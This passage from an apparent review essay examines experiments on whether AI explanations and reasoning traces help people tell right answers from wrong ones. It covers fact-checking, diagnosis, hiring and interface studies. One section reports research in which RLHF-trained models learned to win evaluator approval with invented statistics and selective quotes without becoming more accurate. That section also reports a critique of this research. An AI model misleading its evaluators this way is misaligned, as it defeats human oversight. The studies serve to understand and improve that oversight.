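People accepted 86.7 per cent of the answers when they called the raw trace helpful and 35.6 per cent when they called it unhelpful, but they judged fewer answers correctly when they called it helpful (55.8 per cent, against 66.7 per cent). They rated the trace after deciding about the answer, so they may often have called it helpful largely because they had believed the answer. A company that chose the format users called most helpful would pick the one-sided explanation, and people accepted the most wrong answers with that format.

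### Arguments for and against

Researchers had tried two-sided explanations before reasoning models existed. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true, 20 claims each. The claims came from a game in which players write statements about Wikipedia articles to fool one another. Some people saw a one-sided explanation that called the claim true or false. Others saw two explanations, one arguing each side, ten passages from Wikipedia, the passages together with the one-sided explanation, or only the claim. GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations.

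One-sided explanations raised people's accuracy in judging claims from 59 to 74 per cent. People did about as well with Wikipedia passages, at 73 per cent, but took two and a half minutes per claim instead of the one minute they took with explanations. However, when the explanation reached the wrong verdict, people were right only 35 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for people who judged the same claims without help.

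Two-sided explanations raised accuracy from 35 to 56 per cent on claims where the one-sided explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87 to 73 per cent on claims where the one-sided explanation was right. Because GPT-3.5 was right about 78 per cent of the claims, the extra caution led to fewer right judgements overall.

The same rates also give d′ if we treat the one-sided explanation's verdict as the advice. People who read that explanation agreed with its verdict 87 per cent of the time when it was right and 65 per cent when it was wrong, a d′ of 0.74. People who read both sides reached the same verdict 73 and 44 per cent of the time, a d′ of 0.76. The opposing argument made people less likely to accept the verdict, but hardly any better at telling when it was wrong. People who read only Wikipedia passages had a d′ of about 0.91.

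The results on the exam problems were similar. Two-sided explanations brought acceptance bias back to the level of the answer-only group, but raised d′ by only 0.10 over one-sided explanations. Their most consistent benefit is therefore cancelling the extra acceptance that one-sided explanations produce. This helps when a model is often wrong or its errors are serious, but may do more harm than good when the model is accurate and its errors are minor.

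Two-sided explanations are of limited help because a model can argue for almost anything. One claim in the study by Si and colleagues was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for wins. The argument against the claim correctly ranked him fifth, but some people believed the argument for it, which only repeated that he was third. In about 42 per cent of the reasons they gave, people in the study said they had chosen whichever side seemed more convincing.

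Arguments against a right answer can make it look wrong. In an example that Palod and colleagues published, R1 evaluated an integral correctly. The arguments against its answer listed mistakes that someone might make, such as treating an even function as odd, but identified none in the actual solution. A reader who knows enough mathematics can take the lack of a real objection as a good sign, but someone who knows less may reject the answer.

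### Explanations and sources

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people eight factual questions, each with two possible answers. A fictional model called Theta answered half of them correctly. Some answers came with a one-paragraph explanation, some with three web links, some with both and some with neither. ChatGPT wrote each explanation after the researchers told it which answer to defend.

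| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ (own calculation) | Acceptance bias (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | 0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | 0.86 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | 0.79 |

A negative d′ means that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers deliberately chose questions that fewer than half of people get right unaided, so the wrong answers tended to look more plausible. Explanations mainly made people more likely to accept an answer. Links helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. When there was no explanation, links raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones.

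Of the 308 people, 189 never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link got the right answer 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who had links but ignored them. More careful people may be more likely to click, which could explain the difference. The links were also real and mostly accurate, which users of an ordinary chatbot can't assume.

This experiment gives the clearest evidence that an explanation can lead people to stop checking. Kim and colleagues let people write a follow-up question to Theta if they were not satisfied. People did so for 65.3 per cent of wrong answers that came with neither an explanation nor links, but for 27.6 per cent of wrong answers that came with an explanation. The drop was about as large for right answers, so an explanation evidently satisfied readers whether or not the answer was right.

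### Flaws that readers notice

Readers most often catch a wrong answer by noticing a contradiction. In the fact-checking study, when people judged a claim correctly despite a wrong one-sided explanation, they had noticed the explanation contradicting itself in 40.7 per cent of cases. For example, one explanation called a claim about a judge's death and burial false, then listed facts that confirmed it.

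Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half. People still accepted 69.7 per cent of the answers with these contradictions, compared with 83.3 per cent of wrong answers with consistent explanations. This suggests they helped some readers, but the comparison is rough because the contradictions arose by chance in only three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways.

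Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted flaws in some of the reasoning chains they showed people. Each of 800 people read one chain, which discussed a picture and a short text and ended with a verdict on whether the behaviour described was morally acceptable. The chain was either sound or had one flaw, and people said whether they saw a factual or logical error in it. The d′ for noticing flaws uses the share of flawed chains in which people reported an error in place of the share of right answers accepted, and the share of sound chains in which they reported one in place of the share of wrong answers accepted.

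| Reasoning chain | People who reported an error | d′ for noticing the flaw (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | – |
| Important step left out | 39.4% | 0.75 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.5 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.4 |

People did much better here than on the exam problems, but the researchers had asked them directly whether the reasoning contained an error, which ordinary chatbot users aren't asked. Participants could also check invented details against the picture. The task was to find flawed reasoning, not wrong answers. Moral verdicts often have no agreed right answer, and the researchers varied the verdict separately from the flaw.

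People who missed a flaw in the reasoning chain rated their trust in the system at 3.12 out of 7, almost the same as people who read a sound chain (3.23). Those who noticed the flaw rated their trust at 1.99. A flaw therefore seems to lower trust only when readers notice it, although the experiment didn't control who noticed.

Missing steps were the hardest flaw for readers to find because, unlike a contradiction, a missing step leaves nothing on the page to point to. They were also the most common flaw when Park and colleagues examined reasoning from six current models with no planted errors. Park and colleagues concede that some readers may have thought the missing step too obvious to need stating, in which case not reporting it was hardly a mistake.

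Knowing what kinds of flaw to look for may help. The researchers also had an AI model check the chains. When told to look for errors in general, it found 31 per cent of the missing steps. When given a list of the kinds of flaw, it found 79 per cent. It wrongly flagged about 20 per cent of the sound chains in both cases. When told to look specifically for missing steps, it found 90 per cent but wrongly flagged half of the sound chains. The researchers did not test whether a list would help human readers.

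### Length, tone and stated certainty

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) found that longer explanations made people more confident in AI models' answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Across the experiments, 301 people each read 40 answers by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, most with explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers measured how well people distinguished right answers from wrong ones using AUC, the probability that a person gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

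With the models' ordinary explanations, readers distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60, which corresponds to a d′ of a little over 0.3. The models' internal probabilities had an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78. So the models had information about which of their answers were likely to be wrong, but their explanations didn't convey most of it to readers.

The researchers then varied the length of the explanations. People were most confident after long explanations, typically around 100 words, less confident after short ones of about 30, and least confident when the model stated only its answer and how sure it was, in about nine words. The longer explanations made people more likely to accept an answer, but apparently no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. AUC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the nine-word statements, and the analysis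 favoured no real difference between them.

In the same experiments, people were much less confident in an answer that began "I am not sure" than in one that began "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which this wording matched the model's internal probability, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They chose these cases after the experiment, so the result simulates such a model but doesn't test one. It still suggests that hedges help readers if they are more common on wrong answers.

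An expression of certainty can be just as influential, even when it is unrelated to accuracy. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed 68 people six factual answers each, with either correct or flawed reasoning. The researchers ended some of the reasoning with a sentence expressing the model's confidence or doubt, whether or not the reasoning was sound. People accepted 96 per cent of answers after a confident sentence, 91 per cent when there was no such sentence and 84 per cent after a doubtful one. That 12-point range is larger than the 8-point gap between answers with correct reasoning (94 per cent accepted) and those with flawed reasoning (86 per cent).

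This drop of 8 points shows that some readers paid attention to the content, but not that doing so helped them. In the example that Sun and colleagues published, the reasoning includes the false claim that Miami is in California, but the final answer, that Miami is not on the West Coast, is right. Someone who rejected that answer because of the flaw would have relied on it too little. The researchers varied whether the reasoning was correct, not whether the answer was, so their results can't show how well people told right answers from wrong ones.

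Park and colleagues also varied the tone of their reasoning chains, replacing words such as "might" with words such as "definitely". People reported errors in 50.4 per cent of the hedged chains, 47.0 per cent of the neutral ones and 40.5 per cent of the confident ones, while their trust hardly changed. The researchers conclude that a confident tone discourages scrutiny. However, these percentages seem to include the sound chains, because the average for the flawed chains alone was about 58 per cent. Some of the drop may therefore come from people reporting fewer errors in sound chains. A confident tone may make people less likely to object to any chain, sound or flawed, without changing how well they tell the two apart.

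### Training models to win approval

Contradictions help readers spot wrong answers because the two tend to appear together, but a model could learn to avoid contradictions without getting more answers right. Developers commonly train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of answer that people rate highly. If people highly rate wrong answers that sound right, training could produce more such answers.

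Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested for this effect in small models. Evaluators had three minutes to check an answer and its supporting argument against a long passage, or ten minutes to check a computer program. After the models were trained with RLHF, evaluators approved more of their work, although it was hardly more accurate. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent in one version of the reading task and from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent in another. For wrong programs, it rose from 29.6 to 47.9 per cent. The evaluators spent at least as long checking as before, so they had not just become careless.

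Before training, the models often contradicted themselves when they defended a wrong answer, and evaluators noticed. In one case, a model started out arguing for one option and ended up arguing for the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent and relied on invented statistics or selective quotations. The programs the models wrote also became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on a few simple tests of their own, which wrong programs often passed.

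In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later article for ICLR Blogposts, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found serious problems with how Wen and colleagues had trained the models. They report that the training process cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the questions became unanswerable. The system that scored the answers never saw the passages. Under these conditions, a model can learn to give convincing answers but has little chance of learning to give correct ones.

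They reran one version of the reading task with a newer model and the full passages, and accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators or rerun the other version. They also did not rerun the programming task, where they found that about a third of the problems had been cut short too. The original experiment is still good evidence that people miss errors in polished, consistent arguments, but much weaker evidence that ordinary training on human approval leads models to write such arguments.

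## Whether people and models decide better together

Premise 5 is that people who are better at judging a model's answers also make better decisions with its help. But a pharmacist who rejects the 24-hour schedule for levofloxacin still has to find the right one.

### How acceptance turns into accuracy

Complementary performance means that a person and a model together get more decisions right than either would alone. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, call this the key challenge now that AI is part of decisions about health, safety and finance. Augmentation is a less demanding result, in which the person does better with the model than without it. It is enough for a hospital if the law requires a pharmacist to approve every dose. But if only accuracy matters and the model does better alone than with the pharmacist, the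 hospital would make more correct decisions without the pharmacist.

Joint accuracy depends on five numbers. Let m be the model's accuracy, R the share of its right answers that the person accepts, and W the share of its wrong answers that the person accepts. After rejecting an answer, the person gets a share p of cases right if the model was right, and a share q if the model was wrong. Then

joint accuracy = m × [R + (1 − R) × p] + (1 − m) × (1 − W) × q.

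The p accounts for cases where someone rejects a right answer but still reaches it, for example by recalculating a dose and getting the same result.

Suppose a model is right 80 per cent of the time and the person accepts 60 per cent of its wrong answers. After a rejection, the person is right in 60 per cent of the cases where the model was right and in 50 per cent of those where it was wrong. If the person accepts 95 per cent of right answers, joint accuracy is

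0.8 × (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.6) + 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 82.4 per cent.

If the person accepts only 75 per cent of right answers, joint accuracy is 76 per cent, which is worse than the model alone. In every 100 decisions, both people correct 4 of the model's mistakes, but the more trusting person replaces 1.6 right answers with wrong ones, while the more suspicious person replaces 8.

A person's review helps less as the model improves. With a model that is right 95 per cent of the time, even the more trusting person would correct only 1 wrong answer per 100 decisions and replace 1.9 right answers with wrong ones. Joint accuracy would be 94.1 per cent, slightly below the model's own, although the same person improved on the weaker model's accuracy.

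Better discrimination between right and wrong answers doesn't guarantee better joint decisions either. Suppose a reasoning chain cuts acceptance of wrong answers from 60 to 30 per cent and acceptance of right answers from 95 to 85 per cent. The person's d′ rises from about 1.4 to 1.6, but joint accuracy falls from 82.4 to 82.2 per cent. The person rejects many more wrong answers but can correct only half of them, and the extra rejections of right answers outweigh that gain.

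A chain can also help people correct the wrong answers they reject, even if they reject no more of them than before. A pharmacist who sees "132 kg" in the chain can tell that the model used the wrong weight and redo the calculation with the right one. If chains like this raised q from 50 to 90 per cent and changed nothing else, joint accuracy would rise from 82.4 to 85.6 per cent.

The fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues shows why a study needs to compare people who use a model with both people alone and the model alone. The model's explanations made people much more accurate than they were alone, but they were still slightly less accurate than the model.

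### Averages over hundreds of experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. From these they took 370 effect sizes, each comparing people alone, an AI alone and the two together. They repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), using almost entirely different studies. The table gives the results as Hedges' g, the difference in average performance, measured in standard deviations. A negative number means the combination did worse.

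| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Together v. people alone (95% interval) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Together v. the better of the two (95% interval) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Explanations | No significant effect | Larger gain over people alone |

Both reviews found augmentation but, on average, no complementary performance. The older one is now mainly of historical interest because it covers few systems that write text. Its average also obscures a trend: *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that in the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone, people and models together did neither better nor worse than the better partner.

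The 2024 review found that people and AI together did better than either alone when people were the stronger partner (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). One research team saw both patterns when it used the same design for several tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. On pictures of birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent.

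Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. Skilled people are also more often right after they reject an answer. According to the formula, they would therefore correct more wrong answers and replace fewer right answers with wrong ones, even if they were no better at choosing which answers to reject.

The 2024 review found that explanations made no significant difference, and suggested that researchers give them less attention. Gagan Bansal and colleagues reported a similar result in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021). They chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that each had a fair chance of correcting the other. People working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone, but explanations didn't add to the gain. Explanations made people more likely to accept the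 AI's recommendation whether or not it was right.

Newer reviews are slightly more favorable to explanations. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), a meta-analysis of explainable AI, finds a small average gain from adding explanations to an AI's advice, with larger gains in studies at higher risk of bias. In the 2026 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, people improved more over their unaided performance when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

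That last result doesn't show that explanations helped people check. In the same review, people gained most when the AI performed better than they did, and anyone working with a better-performing AI gains by accepting more of its answers, whether or not they have good reason to. Vaccaro and colleagues report no similar link between explanations and complementary performance. They also call these comparisons exploratory, since studies with explanations may differ from the others in many ways. AI agents did nearly all the work of the review, from finding papers to extracting numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes included a measurement of the AI's performance alone.

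Individual studies have found mixed results. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o solved more problems than GPT-4o did alone, apparently because they drew out useful answers and checked them for errors. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) found that AI-assisted teams outperformed AI-led teams, but not human-only teams, at checking whether published social science could be reproduced.

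### Radiologists with step-by-step explanations

The most favorable result for showing a model's reasoning comes from medicine. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases each. Each case had a short description and one or two scans, and the radiologists typed their diagnosis instead of picking it from a list. The researchers randomly assigned each radiologist to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4: a short answer of about 63 words, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a step-by-step explanation of a single diagnosis in about 189 words.

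| Advice | Radiologists | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over no AI, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 24 | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Five diagnoses | 30 | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step by step | 23 | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |

Radiologists with step-by-step explanations also did 7.2 points better than those with short answers, though the interval for that difference runs from 0.3 to 14.2. Stefan Feuerriegel, one of the researchers, says in LMU University Hospital's *Medical diagnoses* (2026) that people can use such systems much more effectively if they ask them to explain their reasoning as well as give an answer.

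However, the advice also differed in accuracy. GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when it explained its steps and 15 when it gave a short answer. That one case could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points, if everyone who got the wrong advice on it would otherwise have been right. The short answers also included some explanation. The published example gives two short paragraphs of findings before the conclusion, so the experiment partly compares a short explanation with a long one.

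Spitzer and colleagues tried several adjustments:

- When they allowed for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right, the step-by-step group still did better than the short-answer group, with odds of a correct diagnosis about 1.7 times as high.
- When they kept only the cases in which all three kinds of advice were equally right or equally wrong, accuracy was 94.0 per cent with steps, 89.6 per cent with short answers and 95.8 per cent with lists. Steps no longer had a significant effect.
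- When they allowed for decision time, the length of the advice and the length of the radiologist's answer, the gain over no AI fell from 12.2 points to 4.6, and the advantage over short answers to 2.5.
- When they allowed for the radiologists' experience and skills, the gain over no AI rose to 15.1 points. They put the advantage over short answers at 7.0 points, no longer significant, but print the same figures for a second comparison, so one of the two may be a slip.

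None of these estimates can be taken as the true effect. If a longer explanation works by giving radiologists more to examine, or by getting them to spend more time on the case, holding length and time constant removes part of the benefit. Keeping only the cases with matching advice leaves easy ones, where there was little room to improve. But the adjustments do show that the 12.2-point figure is a poor estimate of what the steps alone contributed.

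The radiologists had no time limit, and the main article doesn't report how long each group took. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that steps saved them work.

#### Did the steps expose mistakes?

The researchers attribute the gain to radiologists' better judgment of when to follow GPT-4. They measured the share of cases in which a radiologist's diagnosis matched GPT-4's (adherence) and the share in which it differed (overriding).

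| Adherence when | Short answer | Five diagnoses | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis right, explanation right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Diagnosis wrong, explanation right | 25.0% | 63.3% | no cases |
| Diagnosis wrong, explanation wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists did much better with step-by-step explanations than with lists, which often led them into error. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options looks complete and discourages doctors from thinking of a sixth. But steps did not help radiologists reject more mistakes than short answers did. They overrode about 70 per cent of wrong diagnoses with steps and 69 to 75 per cent with short answers. With steps, they agreed more often with correct diagnoses, especially when the explanation contained an error. If they had been testing each step,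 they should have been more hesitant in those cases.

A radiologist who agrees with GPT-4 may have reached the same diagnosis independently, so agreement doesn't necessarily mean acceptance. The wrong diagnoses also came from few cases (four with steps, five with short answers and seven with lists), and the cases may have differed between formats.

GPT-4 alone still outperformed every group of radiologists, so the experiment found augmentation without complementary performance. The formula shows that the step-by-step group had little trouble rejecting GPT-4's wrong diagnoses but more trouble finding the right ones. They overrode 70 per cent of the wrong diagnoses, which gave them a chance to correct about 14 decisions in every 100, and they spoiled at most about 7 by overriding right ones. To finish below GPT-4's 80 per cent, they must have found the right diagnosis in only about half of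 the cases where they overrode a wrong one, or fewer.

These explanations also differ from what a reasoning model displays. The researchers told GPT-4 to explain step by step. In the published example, it names the cancer in its first sentence and then lists the supporting findings, so the text is closer to a post-hoc explanation than to a reasoning trace.

### When the person knows something the model doesn't

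A pharmacist may have met the patient and know that he is a small man. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested how people use this kind of knowledge. They asked 752 people recruited online to act as hiring managers. Participants studied ten past decisions and then judged 40 candidates, first alone and then again after seeing an AI's recommendation. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision.

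For the first 20 candidates, people and the AI saw the same two scores, for education and experience. For the other 20, people also saw a score for personality fit, which had more weight than either of the others in the formula that produced the correct answers. The researchers told participants that the AI did not have this score. They had set up the task so that people were less accurate than the AI when both saw the same scores, but more accurate when they also had the personality score.

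One group saw only the AI's recommendation, after a message saying the AI was thinking. A second group saw one paragraph of reasoning, and a third group saw three paragraphs.

| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, person has the extra score | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra score, in points | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

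People in every group used the extra score well and agreed with the AI less once they had it. Those who saw reasoning reduced their agreement less and gained significantly less accuracy. Chen and colleagues conclude that displayed reasoning makes people rely less on what they know. A single paragraph of reasoning affected agreement about as much as longer reasoning did.

The smaller gains exaggerate the harm, however, because a group that starts out more accurate will gain less even if it ends at the same accuracy. Chen and colleagues also report that reasoning made people modestly more accurate with the first 20 candidates, when relying on the AI was sensible.

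The agreement figures put a rough limit on this effect. Hiring is a yes-or-no choice, so each extra agreement with the AI makes a decision either right or wrong. Unless reasoning also made people reject more of the AI's mistakes, their early accuracy can't have risen by more than their agreement did, which was 1.3 points with brief reasoning and 2.0 with extensive reasoning. The gains were smaller by 2.0 and 3.2 points, so up to about two-thirds of the shortfall could come from the better start. That would leave a real loss of at least 0.7 and 1.2 points in final accuracy, which is small compared with the 15 or more points the extra score added.

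The text that people saw was also more one-sided than most raw traces. The researchers had a model rewrite the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the extensive version, they asked for three reasons supporting the final decision, told in the first person as if the writer were working things out on the spot. For the brief version, they ruled out phrases such as "difficult to decide". The rewriting probably removed any doubts in the original that might have prompted people to use their own information.

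### Why the two results point in different directions

Radiologists did better with reasoning, while hiring managers with private knowledge did slightly worse. In both studies, reasoning made people agree with the AI more. This tended to help the radiologists because GPT-4 was a better diagnostician than they were. It also helped the hiring managers before they had the personality score, but once they had it, they knew more than the AI, and agreeing with it more tended to hurt their decisions. On this reading, neither study shows much improvement in how well people checked the AI's answers.

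The headline figures also come from different comparisons. The 12.2-point difference is between advice plus reasoning and no AI at all, whereas Chen and colleagues compared reasoning with advice alone. The fair comparison from the radiology study is the unadjusted 7.2-point gain over short answers.

Still, when GPT-4 wrote that a scan showed a mass behind the eye, the radiologists could check the scan. The hiring managers could compare the AI's argument with the ten past decisions, but those decisions didn't determine the right answer. Two past candidates had identical scores for education and experience, and only one got the job. An argument from such precedents can be accurate in every detail and still lead to the wrong decision.

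Private knowledge may be easier to use when it contradicts a specific line of the model's reasoning. A pharmacist who has met the patient can object to a line that wrongly gives his weight as 132 kg. In the hiring task, no line mentioned personality, so the extra personality score didn't contradict anything in the reasoning. People had to remember that the argument left personality out and decide how much that mattered, while reading a confident case for one side. This explanation fits the results, but Chen and colleagues didn't compare different kinds of private knowledge.

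Data analysis is another task in which readers can compare steps with the evidence. In *The Impact of Chain-of-Thought Display*, Schelhorn, Gnewuch and Maedche (2025) gave 84 people an AI assistant for analysing data. Those who saw its reasoning had better "representational fidelity", which roughly means they got a more accurate picture of the data from the system. The researchers infer that this more accurate picture in turn helped people with the task. Such an indirect effect is weaker evidence than a higher score on the task, and it doesn't show whether people working with the assistant did better than the assistant alone.

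### What expertise protects against

Chen and colleagues think experts such as doctors might trust their own knowledge and resist bad advice, or might find an argument in their own professional language especially convincing.

A study of chest scans, published in August 2026 by Jiyoung Song and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital, supports the first possibility, with a qualification. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that ten readers diagnosed 100 cases, first alone and then with help from a model. RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap* adds that they chose from a list of options and were randomly assigned one of two models. GPT-5, working from radiologists' written descriptions, was right 76 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, working from the images, was right 27 per cent of the time.

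The researchers also rated the quality of each rationale. Better rationales raised the odds of readers accepting a wrong suggestion by a factor of 1.71, but a right one by only about 1.27 (reported as an odds ratio of 0.79 for rejecting it). In one case, the model mistook a benign-looking tumour of the chest lining for a cancer called synovial sarcoma but gave a good rationale, and four of five readers agreed with it. In another, the model correctly identified a rare fungal infection, and its excellent rationale persuaded all three readers who had first chosen a different diagnosis.

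Greater expertise roughly halved the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion (odds ratio 0.54). But the study had only ten readers and did not randomize the quality of rationales. Cases that are easy to argue well may differ from the rest in other ways.

Experts also have less to gain. In a study of brain scans by Severin Schramm and colleagues, reported by AuntMinnieEurope, a model's help improved accuracy most for less experienced readers and only marginally for expert neuroradiologists. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes lay people who judged whether moles were cancerous. Every kind of explanation made them more accurate, largely because they deferred to the AI. Explanations may therefore most help the people who check least, and those people gain only as long as the model is more accurate than they are.

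An expert may contribute more before the model answers than after it. In Song's study, a model given radiologists' descriptions was far more accurate than one given only images. AuntMinnie credits the descriptions, but the two setups also used different models, so it is unclear how much each contributed. In their 2026 review, Vaccaro and colleagues likewise found better results relative to the stronger partner when people and AI handled different parts of a task (p = 0.031). In most experiments on reasoning chains, by contrast, the model produces a complete answer and the person only judges it.

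### Learning when to overrule a particular model

Even a doctor who knows a great deal of medicine may know very little about where a given model goes wrong. People can learn this if they are told the right answer after each decision, but most experiments don't tell them. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) found that only ten of the 74 papers behind the 2024 review included such feedback.

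Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI gave explanations. With explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31, interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (g = 0.3, interval −0.18 to 0.48). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help only when people can learn how much to believe them.

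The evidence for this is weak. Only 24 effect sizes come from conditions with both explanations and feedback, and their interval includes zero. No study in the set compared the same task with and without feedback, so the studies that gave feedback may have used tasks that suited people better. Chen and colleagues withheld feedback to stop the groups from learning at different rates, so participants had no chance to discover that the AI's confident paragraphs were often wrong about candidates with an unusual personality score.

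Feedback is also harder to get outside a laboratory. Berger and colleagues warn that people learn little from feedback that is late or unreliable. If a pharmacist approves too high a dose of levofloxacin for an 80-year-old man and the patient becomes confused a few days later, ward staff may attribute the confusion to his infection or age, and the pharmacist may never hear about it.

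## Ways of presenting reasoning that help people check it

A developer who wants the pharmacist to catch the misread weight can make the mistake easier to find or give the pharmacist more reason to look for it. Developers use clearer layouts to reduce the effort of checking. They use delays, warnings and requests for the person's own answer to stop people from accepting an answer at a glance, though these often increase the effort.

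### Plain steps, plans and sub-questions

Lim and colleagues tested whether more organised reasoning is easier to check. They had GPT-5 solve the same problems in six ways and showed the results to 50 students at one university. The problems were school mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions that drew on several passages of text.

The model answered in six formats. The first was a direct answer, and the second was plain steps, prompted with "let's think step by step". In the third, the model wrote a plan and then carried it out. In the fourth, it split the problem into sub-questions, and in the fifth, it applied a general template taken from earlier problems. In the sixth, it produced separate chains of reasoning, and the answer was chosen by a vote across them.

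The researchers planted one error in some of the chains, such as a wrong calculation or a false premise. For each chain, students picked the faulty step, reported no error or said they couldn't tell.

| Format | Noticed the planted error | Picked the right step, if they picked one | False alarms on sound chains | Votes for most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 11 |
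| Plan, then solve | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 13 |
| Sub-questions | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 11 |
| Template | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 7 |
| Several chains and a vote | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 0 |
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 3 |

Lim and colleagues conclude that the formats people prefer are not the ones that help them verify. The counts only partly support this. Plan-then-solve was the favourite by two votes and led to three extra false alarms. Students noticed that something was wrong over 90 per cent of the time with every format. Only the difference in how often they found the faulty step, 21 of 22 against 12 of 21, is too large to attribute easily to chance.

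Finding the incorrect step still spares the reader from redoing the whole calculation. A plan may make that step harder to find by repeating the mistake. If an incorrect weight of 132 kg appears in the plan and again in the working, a reader may pick the wrong place as the source of the error. The researchers did not test this explanation.

The comparison has other limits. Only the sub-question and template formats had errors planted in the factual questions, so the scores for those two formats come from a different mix of problems. The researchers also kept only the 27 of 140 problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in all six formats. Students were therefore told to look for a planted flaw in problems the model could already solve, which is a different task from deciding whether to accept an answer that might be wrong.

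### One step at a time, beside the question

A better display can help people check reasoning even if the reasoning stays the same. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, 125 undergraduates each reviewed ten solutions to school mathematics problems. One group read ordinary step-by-step text. The others used interactive versions that showed the steps one at a time as text, as lines of simple code, or as a diagram linking each quantity to those calculated from it.

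All the interactive versions kept the question and a list of its numbers next to the reasoning, and gave each quantity the same colour wherever it appeared. Readers did not have to scroll back to the question or remember what a number stood for.

| Format | Judged the solution correctly | Found the faulty step | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
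| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

The percentages in the first column are hard to interpret because nine of every ten solutions were wrong. A student who rejected every solution without reading it would have scored 90 per cent, more than any group achieved. Each student saw only one correct solution, so the experiment can barely measure how often students reject correct ones. The second column is better evidence because suspicion alone isn't enough to find the faulty step in a solution of four to seven steps.

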